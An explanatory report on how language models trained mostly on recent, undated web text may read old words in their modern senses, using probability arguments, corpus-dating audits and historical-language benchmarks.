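# Temporal drift in language models: how training on web text affects the reading of historical word meanings

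## Changing word meanings and the claim about web-trained models

Semantic change is a change over time in what a word means or connotes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many text classifiers, learn word meanings from large collections of mostly recent text. Some researchers argue that they therefore read old words in their modern senses. *Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) quotes a sentence that is easy to misread in this way, from an English book it dates to 1900–1949: "I may cut you out of my gold expedition, if you get gay." Most readers today would take this as a threat to drop a partner for being homosexual. In American slang of the period, however, to get gay was to get cheeky, so the speaker is more likely telling the partner not to take liberties.

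Evidence from close to the period supports the slang reading. Mutschmann's *A Glossary of Americanisms* (1931) defines the adjective as "Insolent." Dictionary.com's entry for *gay* still lists "inappropriately forward or bold" as an older slang sense, with an example in which George "got gay" at a Christmas party and swept his boss's wife onto the dance floor. According to *early "gay" cite*, a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, a historical dictionary of American slang shows that "to get gay" was once common for "get uppity." Someone who knew only that *gay* used to mean merry would also misread the line, because cheering up is not a plausible reason to threaten to leave a partner behind.

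The word *gay* had several senses at once for centuries. According to *gay / gaycat* (2023), an article on the etymology site Wordorigins.org, "light-hearted" was well established by the late fourteenth century and remained the main sense until the late twentieth. The word also meant "lascivious," and by 1799 a novelist had called a brothel a "gay house." Queer speakers were calling themselves *gay* by the 1920s, perhaps earlier, but the general public adopted that sense only in the 1960s.

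The same article includes a warning against reading the later sense of *gay* into older texts. The sheet music for Will S. Hays's 1868 song "The Gay Young Clerk in the Dry Goods Store" has an effeminate young man on its cover. In the lyrics he is "nobody's beau," and the effeminate shop clerk was a stock figure in comic writing of the decade. Audiences may well have taken the clerk for queer, but it does not follow that *gay* meant queer in 1868. Context usually helps a reader find the right sense of a word, but here it suggests the wrong one.

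### How meanings change

Linguists sort semantic change into several kinds. A meaning can widen, as with *guy*, which first meant an effigy of Guy Fawkes, then a grotesque-looking person, and by the late 1800s any man. It can narrow, as with *meat*, which meant any solid food in Old English and now means only the flesh of animals. It can become more negative, as with *egregious*, which used to mean remarkably good and now means remarkably bad. It can also become more positive, as with *nice*, which meant "foolish" in medieval English and "agreeable" by 1769. Finally, a word can gain a new sense and keep the old one, as *mouse* did when computers arrived. In that case, the date of a text is not enough to determine the word's meaning, because people still use both senses.

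The linguist Andreas Blank rejected worsening and improving as categories of meaning change, arguing that nobody can classify them objectively. Computational researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring connotation numerically, with a method that depends on how software represents words.

### Tokens, embeddings and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict tokens from the tokens around them, without anyone supplying definitions. Most often it predicts the next token from the ones before. Fine-tuning is shorter training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sentences that people have labelled hateful or harmless.

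An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or token. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Older methods such as Word2Vec give each word a single fixed embedding, so "mouse" has the same one whether it means the animal or the computer device. Large language models use the surrounding passage to compute a new embedding for each occurrence, so they can in principle distinguish the two meanings. It is harder to predict whether they also distinguish a word's 1900 sense from its 2020 sense, because the passage may contain no clue to its date.

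Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, w_1 to w_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Higher values mean a more surprising text. Perplexity bears only indirectly on meaning, however. Old spelling and punctuation can raise it where no word has changed sense, and a model can predict the word *gay* quite well in an old sentence and still go on to explain it wrongly.

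Hegde and colleagues used the older, fixed kind of embedding to track connotation over 250 years. They collected 25,061 English-language books from Project Gutenberg, a free digital library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and divided them into five 50-year intervals from 1750 to 2000. They trained a separate Word2Vec model on each interval and then aligned the five sets of embeddings so that positions in one could be compared with positions in another. For each word in each interval, they looked up its nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar embeddings. They took the closest 20 for which a modern lexicon had human ratings of valence, that is, of how positive or negative a word's connotation is. The average of those ratings became the word's own score for the period:

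valence_t(w) = (1/20) × Σ valence(u), summed over the 20 rated neighbours u of w in period t

Scores run from −1 to 1. *Germs* scores 0.15 for 1750–1799, when the word referred to seeds or the origin of life, and −0.61 for 1950–2000, when it mostly referred to illness. In a lexicon of 335,804 words, Hegde and colleagues counted 7,885 that moved from positive to negative and 8,787 that moved the other way, about 5 percent in total. Most words kept their connotation, so a model that ignored changes in meaning over time would still get most of the words in an old book roughly right.

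These scores are rough. Present-day people supplied the ratings, so if a word's neighbours have changed connotation, their ratings introduce errors into the average. Some values also look wrong. *Bewitchments* scores 1.00 for 1950–2000, which would require practically all 20 neighbours to be at the top of the scale. Copyright keeps most later books out of Project Gutenberg, so this score probably reflects sparse data for those years more than any change in the word.

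### Concept drift and its two directions

Machine-learning researchers have a general name, concept drift, for the problem that changing language poses. Let x be an input, such as a word in its sentence, and y its correct interpretation. Let P_t(x, y) be the probability of meeting that pair in period t. In the broad formal definition, concept drift has taken place between periods t and t′ if

P_t(x, y) ≠ P_t′(x, y)

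for at least some x and y. The probability splits into two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x)

The first factor, P_t(x), describes which texts occur. As whaling declined, people wrote fewer sentences about harpoons, but *harpoon* kept its meaning. The second factor, P_t(y | x), describes what a given text means. In the stricter use of the term, concept drift is a change in this second factor, the relation between an input and its correct interpretation. Questions about old words call for the stricter use. A model may do badly on a whaling log simply because it has processed few such logs, and that failure would not be evidence that any meanings had changed.

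Whether the likeliest interpretation of x has changed depends heavily on how much text x includes. Before radio, to *broadcast* meant to scatter seed. If x is the word alone, its likeliest interpretation has changed since 1900. If x is "the farmer broadcast his oats by hand," the correct interpretation is the same today as it was in 1800, because the other words make the meaning clear. The other words in the gold-expedition sentence help much less. They express a threat and a condition, and both the old and modern senses fit the grammar. Semantic change should therefore cause the most errors where the neighbouring words allow two senses, and a test made up of sentences like the one about oats would make almost any model look good.

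Retrospective drift is the mismatch that arises when a model processes text older than most of its training data, as with the gold-expedition line. Prospective drift arises when language changes after the training data ends. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1900 would face prospective drift when processing a 1930 newspaper report that an orchestra had been broadcast.

A model's training data may well contain old usage, in small amounts and mixed with newer usage, but it cannot contain usage that arose after the data was collected. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. A cue to the date of an old text might help a model use what it has already learned, but no cue can bring out a sense that was coined after the data was collected. Hegde and colleagues mention both problems in their introduction and call for work on them, but define neither.

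### The claim and its parts

In their introduction, published in September 2025, they argue that most large language models learn from near-stationary datasets, meaning text whose language varies little over time. They give Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Wikipedia as examples, and say such sources cover short stretches of time at best. Without some grounding in time, they write, models "risk conflating historical and contemporary meanings," which can distort how the models interpret a text and may "amplify outdated stereotypes and ethical blindspots."

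These claims come before any experiment, and most are hedged: models *risk* conflation, and misreadings *can* distort and *may* amplify. A firmer claim, that present-day classifiers often fail to identify discriminatory language in historical contexts, is accompanied by citations to the papers that introduced two of the tools. The team's own evidence comes later, in a comparison of hate-speech detectors and a set of training runs on successive periods.

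The paper's example of conflation, "Where is the woman to strew the flowers?", is puzzling. No word in it has obviously changed its sense since the eighteenth century, and the introduction does not specify which modern connotation a model would wrongly apply. The gold-expedition line, from a table later in the paper, is a much better example.

The argument combines several claims that could be true or false independently. One is about the training data, and anyone with access to the data could check it by counting. The web does contain old text, since Project Gutenberg alone offers some 73,500 books, so the questions are how much of the training data it makes up and whether it is dated. Project Gutenberg's catalogue usually records when the library released its electronic copy, which can be a century or more after the first edition. Hegde and colleagues could infer no publication year for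 40.7 percent of the books. They also checked 100 books by hand against Open Library, the best of the outside catalogues they tried. It gave a year for 92 of them, and the year was correct for 49, with an average error of about three years. A general crawl of the web is unlikely to be better dated than this curated library.

A fair test of whether models conflate old senses with new ones needs sentences whose period sense is known from independent evidence, as Mutschmann's glossary provides for *gay*, and whose wording does not give the answer away. It also has to distinguish conflation, which means giving a word its modern sense or connotation where the text's period calls for another, from other errors. A model that took "get gay" to mean "become merry" would be wrong, but it would not be conflating, and more old text in its training data might make this mistake more likely.

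If a model conflates a word's older and present-day senses, its recent training data is an obvious possible cause. But the sentence may also be too short to settle the sense, the idiom may be rare in every period, or fine-tuning may have pushed the model towards present-day usage. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to change the period the training text comes from and keep the rest of the model the same. An easier check is to tell an existing model the date of a passage. If the error goes away, the model had already learned the older sense and only needed the date to apply it.

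The claim about stereotypes is the least developed. To amplify a stereotype, a model would have to produce something more prejudiced than the source text, or more prejudiced than a correct reading of it, and a test would need to measure both. The mechanism is also unclear. A model that applies modern connotations to an old book brings *present-day* attitudes into it. It might take a harmless phrase for a slur, or miss an insult that has gone out of use. Amplifying *outdated* stereotypes sounds like a different fault, in which a model absorbs the prejudices of old books and repeats them. It could do that even if it understood every word in its period sense.

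## Why undated, mostly recent text favours modern meanings

A short piece of probability explains why a model trained mostly on recent web text might give old words their modern senses. Suppose someone meets a word w in a context c, meaning the words around it, and wants the probability that w has a particular sense s. The text comes from some period t, but nothing states which one. Then

P(s | w, c) = Σ_t P(s | w, c, t) × P(t | w, c)

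where the sum runs over every period the text might come from. P(s | w, c, t) is the probability of the sense for someone who knows the period: of all the times that writers of that period used this word in this context, the fraction in which they meant s. P(t | w, c) is the probability that the text comes from period t, going only by the word and its context. "Period weight" is a convenient name for it, because the formula is a weighted average of what the word would mean in each period.

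Bayes' rule shows what the period weight depends on:

P(t | w, c) ∝ P(w, c | t) × P(t)

P(t) is the share of the corpus that comes from period t, and P(w, c | t) is how common this wording is in that period's text. When most of the corpus is recent, the weights therefore strongly favour recent periods at the start. Only wording that is much more common in old text can shift them towards earlier periods.

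A language model that predicted its training text perfectly would behave as though it had done this sum, weighting each period by its share of the training data. Real models approximate this behaviour at best, and none carries out the sum explicitly.

When the wording settles the meaning, as in the sentence about the farmer's oats, P(s | w, c, t) is the same for every period, so the weights make no difference. They do matter for ambiguous sentences like the gold-expedition threat.

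### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let 3 percent of a training corpus be old text and 97 percent modern. A certain word has an old sense, which has probability 0.9 in old text and 0.02 in modern text, where it survives in quotations and historical novels. If the word is equally common in both periods and nothing around it hints at a date, the period weights are simply the corpus shares:

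P(old sense) = 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

The modern sense gets the other 0.95. That is right for a sentence drawn at random from the corpus, but misleading for a historian who took the sentence from an old book without saying so.

Now let the sentence contain cues to its date, such as a hansom cab or an old spelling, which are 100 times likelier in old text than in modern text. The period weight for old text becomes

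P(old | cues) = (0.03 × 100) / (0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 1) ≈ 0.76

and the probability of the old sense rises with it:

P(old sense) ≈ 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.02 ≈ 0.69

The corpus is still 97 percent modern. Mixing periods in the training data therefore does not by itself make a model confuse old and new senses. The model can favour the old sense if it has learned that sense and the passage contains enough evidence of its date.

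With these numbers, the old sense becomes more likely than the modern one once the cues are about 39 times as common in old text as in modern text. A chatbot explaining a phrase usually has to choose one meaning. If it always chooses the most likely one, its answer will change from wrong to right at that point, so a small difference in the evidence can determine whether it is correct.

The likelihood ratios of independent cues multiply, so two cues that are each 10 times likelier in old text than in recent text provide as much evidence as one that is 100 times likelier. A page of a Victorian novel may contain dozens of these cues, but a single quoted sentence may have none. The same model could therefore interpret a word correctly in a chapter but wrongly in a sentence quoted from it, so results from tests made up of isolated sentences may not apply to longer passages.

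The word itself can also indicate the period. If it were 10 times as common in old text as in modern text, the period weight for old text would rise from 0.03 to 0.24 even without help from the context, and the old sense would get about 0.23. Words that have nearly died out are therefore fairly safe from being misread in a modern sense. The risk is greatest for words like *gay* and *broadcast*, which people still use often in a newer sense.

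Some clues to a text's age can be misleading. Recent historical novels often mention hansom cabs, so a mention of one is weaker evidence that a text is old. Modernised editions of old plays update the spelling, which removes much of the evidence of the plays' age.

### Two ways to get an old word wrong

A model can fail on an old word because it never learned the old sense, which may have occurred too rarely in the training data or only in passages that left it unclear. In the formula, P(s | w, c, t) is then wrong for the old period. If the model learned a probability of 0.3 for the old sense in old text when the correct value was 0.9, it would still assign that sense no more than 0.3 even if the date were certain.

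A model can also have learned the old sense well but fail to identify the period. In the worked example without cues, P(s | w, c, t) is correct for both periods, but the weight on old text is too small to make the old sense the most probable. Stating the date should help in this case, but not if the model has not learned the old sense.

However, experiments that give models explicit dates need careful interpretation. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) further trained an existing language model on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with the year marked before each passage. When they had the resulting model, TLM-1, fill in the missing name in a sentence about a president who made a speech today, it answered Obama regardless of the year they put in front.

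TLM-1 had nevertheless learned who was president when. Duderstadt and Helm rearranged the problem with Bayes' rule. For a candidate name f, a context c and a year T,

P(f | c, T) = P(T | f, c) / P(T | c) × P(f | c)

P(f | c) is the probability the model gives a name regardless of the date. The researchers replaced it with equal probabilities for the four most likely names, and estimated the other quantities by having the model predict the sentence's year with and without the name filled in. The model's answers then matched each president's term. The researchers suspect that it had overpredicted Obama because of an imbalance in the training text or because of the undated model they had started from.

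This example concerns names rather than word senses, but the model had learned the right answer for each period and did not use it, even when given the year. A model that keeps giving a modern sense after being told the date may therefore have learned the old one too.

### The dates attached to web text

How much weight a model should put on the past depends on its training data, much of which comes from Common Crawl. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the Common Crawl foundation has regularly scanned the public web since 2008. Its archive holds 194.9 billion page captures, 58 percent of which yield at least 500 characters of clean text. *TiC-LM* (2025) sorted 114 of these crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, into a dated English corpus of 2.9 trillion tokens.

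Crawl dates record when a page was downloaded, which may be long after its text was written. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, therefore describe the crawl date as an upper bound. A page saved in 2015 cannot contain text from after 2015, but it can contain text from any time before. They decided against using the dates printed on web pages, since a page published in 2024 may well carry text from 2001. The same page could also carry a chapter from 1851.

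The gap is noticeable even for text that people constantly revise. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and looked for copies of them in the training data of several open models. One of these models, RedPajama, was trained on a Wikipedia download dated March 2023, yet over 80 percent of the Wikipedia copies in its training data were versions from before 2023, mostly because newer crawls had picked up old copies from around the web. The model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, so its knowledge of Wikipedia was some years older than its makers' description suggested.

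*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated the age of the pages in C4, a widely used corpus filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The researchers looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, had first recorded each of a million randomly chosen addresses. By that measure, 92 percent of the text dated from 2011 to 2019, with a tail going back another decade, though the archive had records for only about 65 percent of the addresses. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a similar method on samples of 10,000 documents and found that text from the previous five years dominated two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR.

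These figures show only that the web pages are recent, and the text on them may be older. The Internet Archive began saving the web in 1996, so the method cannot give any document an earlier date. A sermon from 1796 that somebody put online in 2012 counts as text from 2012. In collections of scholarly papers with proper publication dates, *What's In My Big Data?* found a noticeable share of text from before the internet.

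A document in C4 can be much older than its wording. C4's largest single source is Google's patent website, where some of the text comes from scanned paper. Dodge and colleagues note that some older foreign patents went through text recognition and then machine translation into English. These translations put old documents into present-day wording, so a model can't learn from them how people used English words when the patents were written.

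Corpus builders then discard most of the dates that do exist. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their method of processing web text with those behind four well-known corpora, C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. They report that only their method keeps a page's publication date, which it does using existing software. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) had earlier stated that the makers of the Pile, an influential corpus, "have no idea how old the contents" of two of its collections are.

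A model can use a document's stored date only if someone puts it into the text, and text rarely states its own date. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) reports that fewer than 2.5 percent of the documents in dated copies of Wikipedia mention the year of the copy. Books usually have a year printed near the front, but models process long documents in pieces. The open model Olmo 3 handled at most 8,192 tokens at a time in pretraining. The average volume in a large collection of scanned library books is about 230,000 tokens long, which would make about 28 pieces, and only one of them would contain the title page.

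Standard language models have to infer a text's date from clues such as spelling, vocabulary and subject matter, which a short passage may lack. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) concluded that standard models "have no knowledge of what is 'new' and what is 'old'," but this is too strong if taken literally, because those clues give them some evidence of date.

### How much old text there is

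None of these audits counts old books, so they cannot provide P(t) for the formula, but the sizes of known collections give a sense of scale. The main pretraining mix described in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources.

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's libraries, about 242 billion tokens. Roughly 60 percent of the wider collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and another 32 percent has no usable date, even in a research library's catalogue. Added once to the Olmo 3 mix, all the released volumes would make up about 4 percent of the total. That is close to the invented 3 percent in the worked example, but the books are in more than 250 languages, so the share of older English text would be lower.

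In *Filling the Temporal Void*, Momen, Schaaf and Mehler (2025) estimated the missing dates of Project Gutenberg books and assembled a version of the collection with 53,774 books written between 1600 and 2000. It has 3.8 billion tokens, about 0.06 percent of the size of the Olmo 3 mix. The mix itself may contain many Gutenberg texts, some more than once, through copies on the web.

The two shares differ enough to change the outcome. The table repeats the worked example for both, again giving the old sense a probability of 0.9 in old text and 0.02 in modern text.

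| How much likelier the cues are in old text | Probability of the old sense if 3% of the corpus is old | Probability of the old sense if 0.06% is old |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 100 times | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 times | 0.87 | 0.35 |

At the smaller share of old text, cues that would make the meaning clear in the original example have almost no effect. The presence of old books on the web therefore does not refute the claim that models conflate old and modern meanings. Conflation depends on the proportion of old text and how clearly it differs from modern text.

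Even a tiny proportion of the training data can be a lot of text. A word that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens would appear about 38,000 times in 3.8 billion tokens, which should be enough for a model to learn its older meaning. For common words, a model therefore seems more likely to misread the period than to have never learned the older meaning. But a slang idiom such as "get gay" may occur so rarely that the model never learns it.

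### What filtering and deduplication remove

Before training, developers discard much of the text that crawlers collect, and some of their rules remove a lot of text from books. C4's developers dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. That rule would remove most of the text from a book typed or scanned with fixed line breaks, because most of its lines stop in mid-sentence.

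They also removed any document containing a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. According to counts published by Dodge and colleagues, this rule removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and surviving ones about 430. A longer text has more chances to include a listed word, so novels, which are among the longest texts on the web, are especially likely to be removed. The rule may also remove passages that would show how an offensive word was once harmless, or the reverse.

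When developers deduplicate a corpus, or remove repeated text, they often keep the newest copy of a page that appears in several crawls. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) followed this rule, and less than 20 percent of the pages crawled around 2020 survived. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a later corpus of that name whose makers worked from the newest crawl back to the oldest, which also left fewer documents from the early years. This makes a corpus look more recent than it is, because an old book on a website that never changes stays in under the date of its latest crawl.

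Classic novels exist online in many copies, and deduplication removes some of them. Whether this lowers the share of old text depends on how many copies old books have compared with the average page, and on how many copies deduplication misses. Cheng and colleagues found that it often misses texts that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so different editions of the same novel could well remain.

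The evidence that quality filters favour recent pages is mixed. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) studied image addresses from a corpus of captioned pictures and found somewhat higher pass rates for more recent years. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM hardly varied with the year of the crawl. But both results concern the age of web pages, and a filter that treats pages from 2013 and 2023 alike could still reject a badly scanned book from 1823.

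Old books that do get into the training data often carry modern additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) trained a model only on pre-1913 text and had to strip out library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and web addresses. Developers of ordinary models have no particular reason to do this. Their models might even learn to associate library stamps with old prose, but a user who pastes in a single sentence is unlikely to include the stamp, so the model would lack that cue.

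### Is web text near-stationary?

The usual training data changes over time, so Hegde and colleagues' label for it, "near-stationary", is wrong if taken literally. Thomas and colleagues tracked three corpora drawn from Common Crawl, with crawls from 2013 to as late as 2025. Documents became longer, and their grammar, subject matter and average embeddings moved steadily away from those of 2013. The change within one corpus over time could be as large as the difference between two corpora.

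Some of this reflects changes in how text was collected more than changes in language. The sharpest shift in subject matter came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more websites. The estimated amount of machine-written text rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, in the two corpora that extend that far. Both developments changed which texts appear, which can happen without any word changing its meaning.

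The drift does affect models. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of each corpus and tested it on every other year. They measured loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and calculated

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, so the difference is the extra loss from training on the wrong year. It grew steadily with the distance between the years, and was larger when the text was newer than the training data than when it was older. One possible reason is that web crawls contain plenty of writing from earlier years but none from later ones.

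Word meanings also shift within this short span. Fedorova and colleagues trained word embeddings on web pages from 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024. In the earliest set, *AI* was close to words for computer-controlled characters in video games. By 2020–2021 its neighbours included chatbots and driverless vehicles, and by 2024 they related to language models and ChatGPT. In a separate comparison of four words, *legislative* and *jurisdiction* changed least.

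So "near-stationary" is fair only for most words, and only in comparison with the 250 years that Hegde and colleagues study. Their argument does not depend on the label, because a corpus can change a good deal from 2013 to 2025 and still contain very little text from 1850.

An undated corpus could still lead to misreadings even if its text were spread evenly across periods. Suppose half the text in the worked example were old. With no cues, the old sense would then have a probability of 0.46 in every sentence, including new ones. More old text helps a model learn old senses, but without a way to tell the periods apart, it also makes mistakes about new text more likely. The claim about conflation depends on both the small proportion of old text and the missing dates.

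### The possible effect of post-training

After pretraining, developers usually put a model through post-training, where they train it on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, to make it a useful assistant. Most of these examples presumably come from present-day writers or other models and deal with present-day requests. This could make the model favour modern senses in two ways. It could make the model more likely to treat text in general as modern, which would lower the period weight for old text. It could also train the model to explain words as a modern user would expect, even when it has identified a passage as old.

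The way people use chatbots may add to the effect. Someone who asks what "get gay" means in an old sentence normally puts the sentence inside a question in today's English, so the context c contains modern wording unrelated to the quotation's age. An ideal model would date the quotation separately from the question, but a less capable one might average the two dates.

The corpus audits cover only pretraining text, so they cannot settle whether any of this happens. *A Language Model from 1913* evidently treats it as a real risk, since it describes precautions against modern material entering during post-training, but those precautions do not measure the effect. A direct test would give a model the same old sentences before and after post-training and compare the senses it favours. The wording around the sentences would have to stay the same, because otherwise the test could not separate the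 effect of the extra training from the effect of asking a modern question.

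## Tests of how models interpret words in older texts

A model can correctly explain a word's old meaning when asked and still misread the word in an old book. A question about what "to get gay" meant in American slang around 1900 gives the date and suggests that the meaning has changed. A request to summarize a page from an old novel provides neither clue, so the model has to infer the period and recognize that a familiar word may have meant something different.

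Language models can describe an old sense of a word on request more easily than they can apply it unprompted while reading. Most published tests measure either the ability to describe old senses or a skill close to applying them, such as transcribing old print or judging the mood of a passage.

### Describing how a word has changed

The results most favourable to the models come from English-Corpora.org, which hosts large searchable text collections. In *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, Davies compared answers from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini with the Corpus of Historical American English, which has about 475 million words from the 1820s to the 2010s. Davies studied meaning through collocates, the words that tend to appear near a given word.

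When Davies asked which collocates of *chip* might have been more common in the 1800s, GPT-4o gave *wood*, *stone*, *block* and *shoulder*. *Wood*, *block* and *shoulder* are among the corpus's top collocates for that century, and *stone* is further down the list. For the past 50 to 60 years it gave *computer*, *microprocessor*, *silicon*, *potato* and *chocolate*, most of which also matched the corpus. Gemini defined a chip in the 1800s as "a small piece broken or cut off from something larger", then described the later senses in food and electronics. GPT-4o also gave a good account of *hopefully*, which in the early twentieth century mainly meant "in a hopeful manner" and now often means "it is hoped". Davies rates the models' accounts of changing meaning "Very well" in the summary of results.

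This is evidence against the idea that models trained mostly on recent text know only modern senses. It also fits the earlier estimate that a small share of old text should be enough for a model to learn the older senses of common words.

But the evidence on meaning is narrow. The long-run comparison covers two words, *chip* and *women*, and Davies points out that the meaning of *women* did not change, although the way writers described women did. *Chip* is also an easy case because its old sense, as in *wood chip*, is still in use. A harder test would use a sense that is no longer in use, such as *gay* for "cheeky". The rating is Davies's own judgement and is not based on a numerical score, and neither model had to interpret a historical sentence.

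Davies also suspects that the models were partly repeating published research. GPT-4o's account of *women* closely resembled presentations that Davies had given and put online. It listed *empowered*, *independent* and *diverse* as typical recent collocates, but none of the three is on the list from the historical corpus or a similar list from Google Books. The model may have generated words to fit a general idea about social change.

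Davies asked GPT-4o and Gemini in which decade various words first became much more common. For words tied to well-known events or inventions, such as *plutonium* and *malware*, both models were off by 14 years on average. For words without such ties, such as *occupational* and *workflow*, the average error was 28 years for GPT-4o and 32 for Gemini. A model that relied on word frequencies should have done equally well on both lists, so Davies suggests that the models were using general knowledge of history. If so, they should be weakest on words whose history few people have written about, including much old slang.

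Most of the wrong dates were too early, so the errors did not show a general pull towards the present. One exception was *dude*, which became common in the 1880s, when it meant a dandy. GPT-4o gave the right decade, but Gemini chose the 1960s, perhaps because it dated the modern sense. Older periods were not always harder. When Davies asked each model for 15 adjectives that were more common in the 1800s than in recent decades, only three or four of each model's suggestions were poor. About half were poor when the task was to list 15 nouns more typical of the 1960s and 1970s than of the 2000s and 2010s.

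### Filling in a missing word

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?* (Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, 2024) uses the same kind of task to test how well three models fit the English of different periods. The ordinary version, BERT Base, learned from Wikipedia and a collection of modern books. MacBERTh learned from texts dated 1500 to 1950. The third model learned first from modern text, then from British Library books from the nineteenth century onwards.

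The researchers wrote 60 sentences, each with a word missing. Twenty were typical of Early Modern English, the English of Shakespeare's time, 20 were typical of present-day English, and 20 were neutral. They rated each word the models proposed on a scale from −1 (Early Modern) to 1 (modern), according to how it would sound in that sentence. A model's bias on a sentence is the average rating of its guesses, weighted by probability:

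β = Σ p(w) × σ(w)

Here p(w) is the probability the model gave to word w, and σ(w) is the word's rating. The researchers then compared the bias with ρ, the rating of the sentence itself:

δ = 1 − |ρ − β| / 2

The model's adequacy, δ, is 1 when its guesses match the period of the sentence and 0 when they belong to the opposite end of the scale. The table gives each model's top guess for three of the sentences, with its probability and the adequacy score.

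| Sentence | BERT Base | MacBERTh | British Library model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Modern: "Why wilt ___ be offended by that?" | *thou*, 0.71 (adequacy 0.86) | *thou*, 0.99 (adequacy 0.99) | *thou*, 0.57 (adequacy 0.81) |
| Neutral: "Have you come ___ to torment us before the time?" | *here*, 0.92 (adequacy 0.98) | *hither*, 0.74 (adequacy 0.62) | *here*, 0.56 (adequacy 0.94) |
| Modern: "Should men who are known sexual ___ be given a platform?" | *orientation*, 0.72 (adequacy 1.00) | the ending *-ists*, 0.49 (adequacy 0.52) | the ending *-ly*, 0.58 (adequacy 0.50) |

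Across all the sentences, MacBERTh was the most adequate on Early Modern English and BERT Base on modern English. But BERT Base also did well on the first sentence in the table. It had learned enough older English to respond to *wilt*, and it favoured *thou* more strongly than the model with extra training on British Library books. This is expected from the probability argument when a sentence contains a strong cue to its date.

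A guess that suits the period is only indirect evidence that a model knows an old sense of a word. A model can guess *thou* from grammar, since *wilt* is the verb form that goes with it, and neither word has changed its meaning. It may guess *hither* from memory, because the King James Bible has "art thou come hither to torment us before the time?" These models also had to supply a missing word from its context, whereas interpreting a text means working out what a given word means.

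The scoring rewards words that sound right for the period even if they make no sense. BERT Base got a perfect score for "Known sexual orientation be given a platform", which is nonsense, because *orientation* sounds modern. MacBERTh's second choice, *offenders*, fits the sentence well, yet the model's overall score was about half as high. A more informative test would leave the word whose meaning has changed visible and hide a nearby word that depends on that meaning, as in "We were all very gay and ___ that evening." A model that filled the blank with *merry* would at least be treating *gay* as a word for a mood.

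Cuscito and colleagues extended the method to Latin in *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time, Masked Models Disregard That* (2025). They tested seven models on 5,000 Classical sentences from the first century BC and 5,000 in Neo-Latin, the Latin written since the fifteenth century. This time they calculated the word ratings from frequency, counting a word as Classical or Neo-Latin if it was much more common in texts from that period. A guess that matched the original word scored zero, because the models had probably met many of the sentences in training.

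The researchers dropped LatinBERT from the statistical comparison because it often produced misspelt words, probably learned from badly scanned books. Of the other six models, BERT medieval multilingual did best on the Classical sentences, and four were statistically tied for best on the Neo-Latin ones. The differences were small, and most bias scores were close to neutral. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models' training on a mix of Latin from all periods. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that ignoring correct guesses also pushes the scores towards neutral.

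The Latin ratings have even less to do with word senses than the English ones. *Senatus*, "senate", rates as strongly Classical, and *christo*, a form of "Christ", as strongly Neo-Latin. These ratings reflect what people wrote about in each period, which is the factor P_t(x) in the definition of concept drift. *Dei* can mean "of God" or "gods", and a Roman poet and a Renaissance theologian would usually have meant different things by it. The method cannot detect that difference because it only counts how often the word occurs.

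### Transcribing old print

A scanned book has to be transcribed before a model can interpret it, and language models that accept images now do this well. Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, tested 11 of them on 1,030 pages from 428 Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. This period is useful for a test because it falls between two spelling reforms. Peter the Great removed a set of old letters from secular printing in 1708–1710, and the Bolsheviks abolished several more in 1918. A transcription can therefore be recognisably wrong by using either modern spelling or medieval letters that had already gone out of use.

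The language models did well on the usual measure, the share of characters they got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.36 percent wrong, while three conventional text-recognition systems got between 22 and 46 percent wrong on a sample of 100 pages. A small system that Levchenko trained on similar pages got 1.83 percent wrong. The language models did worse on letters specific to the period. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.8 percent of these wrong, and Llama-4 Scout, the weakest model, got 42 percent wrong.

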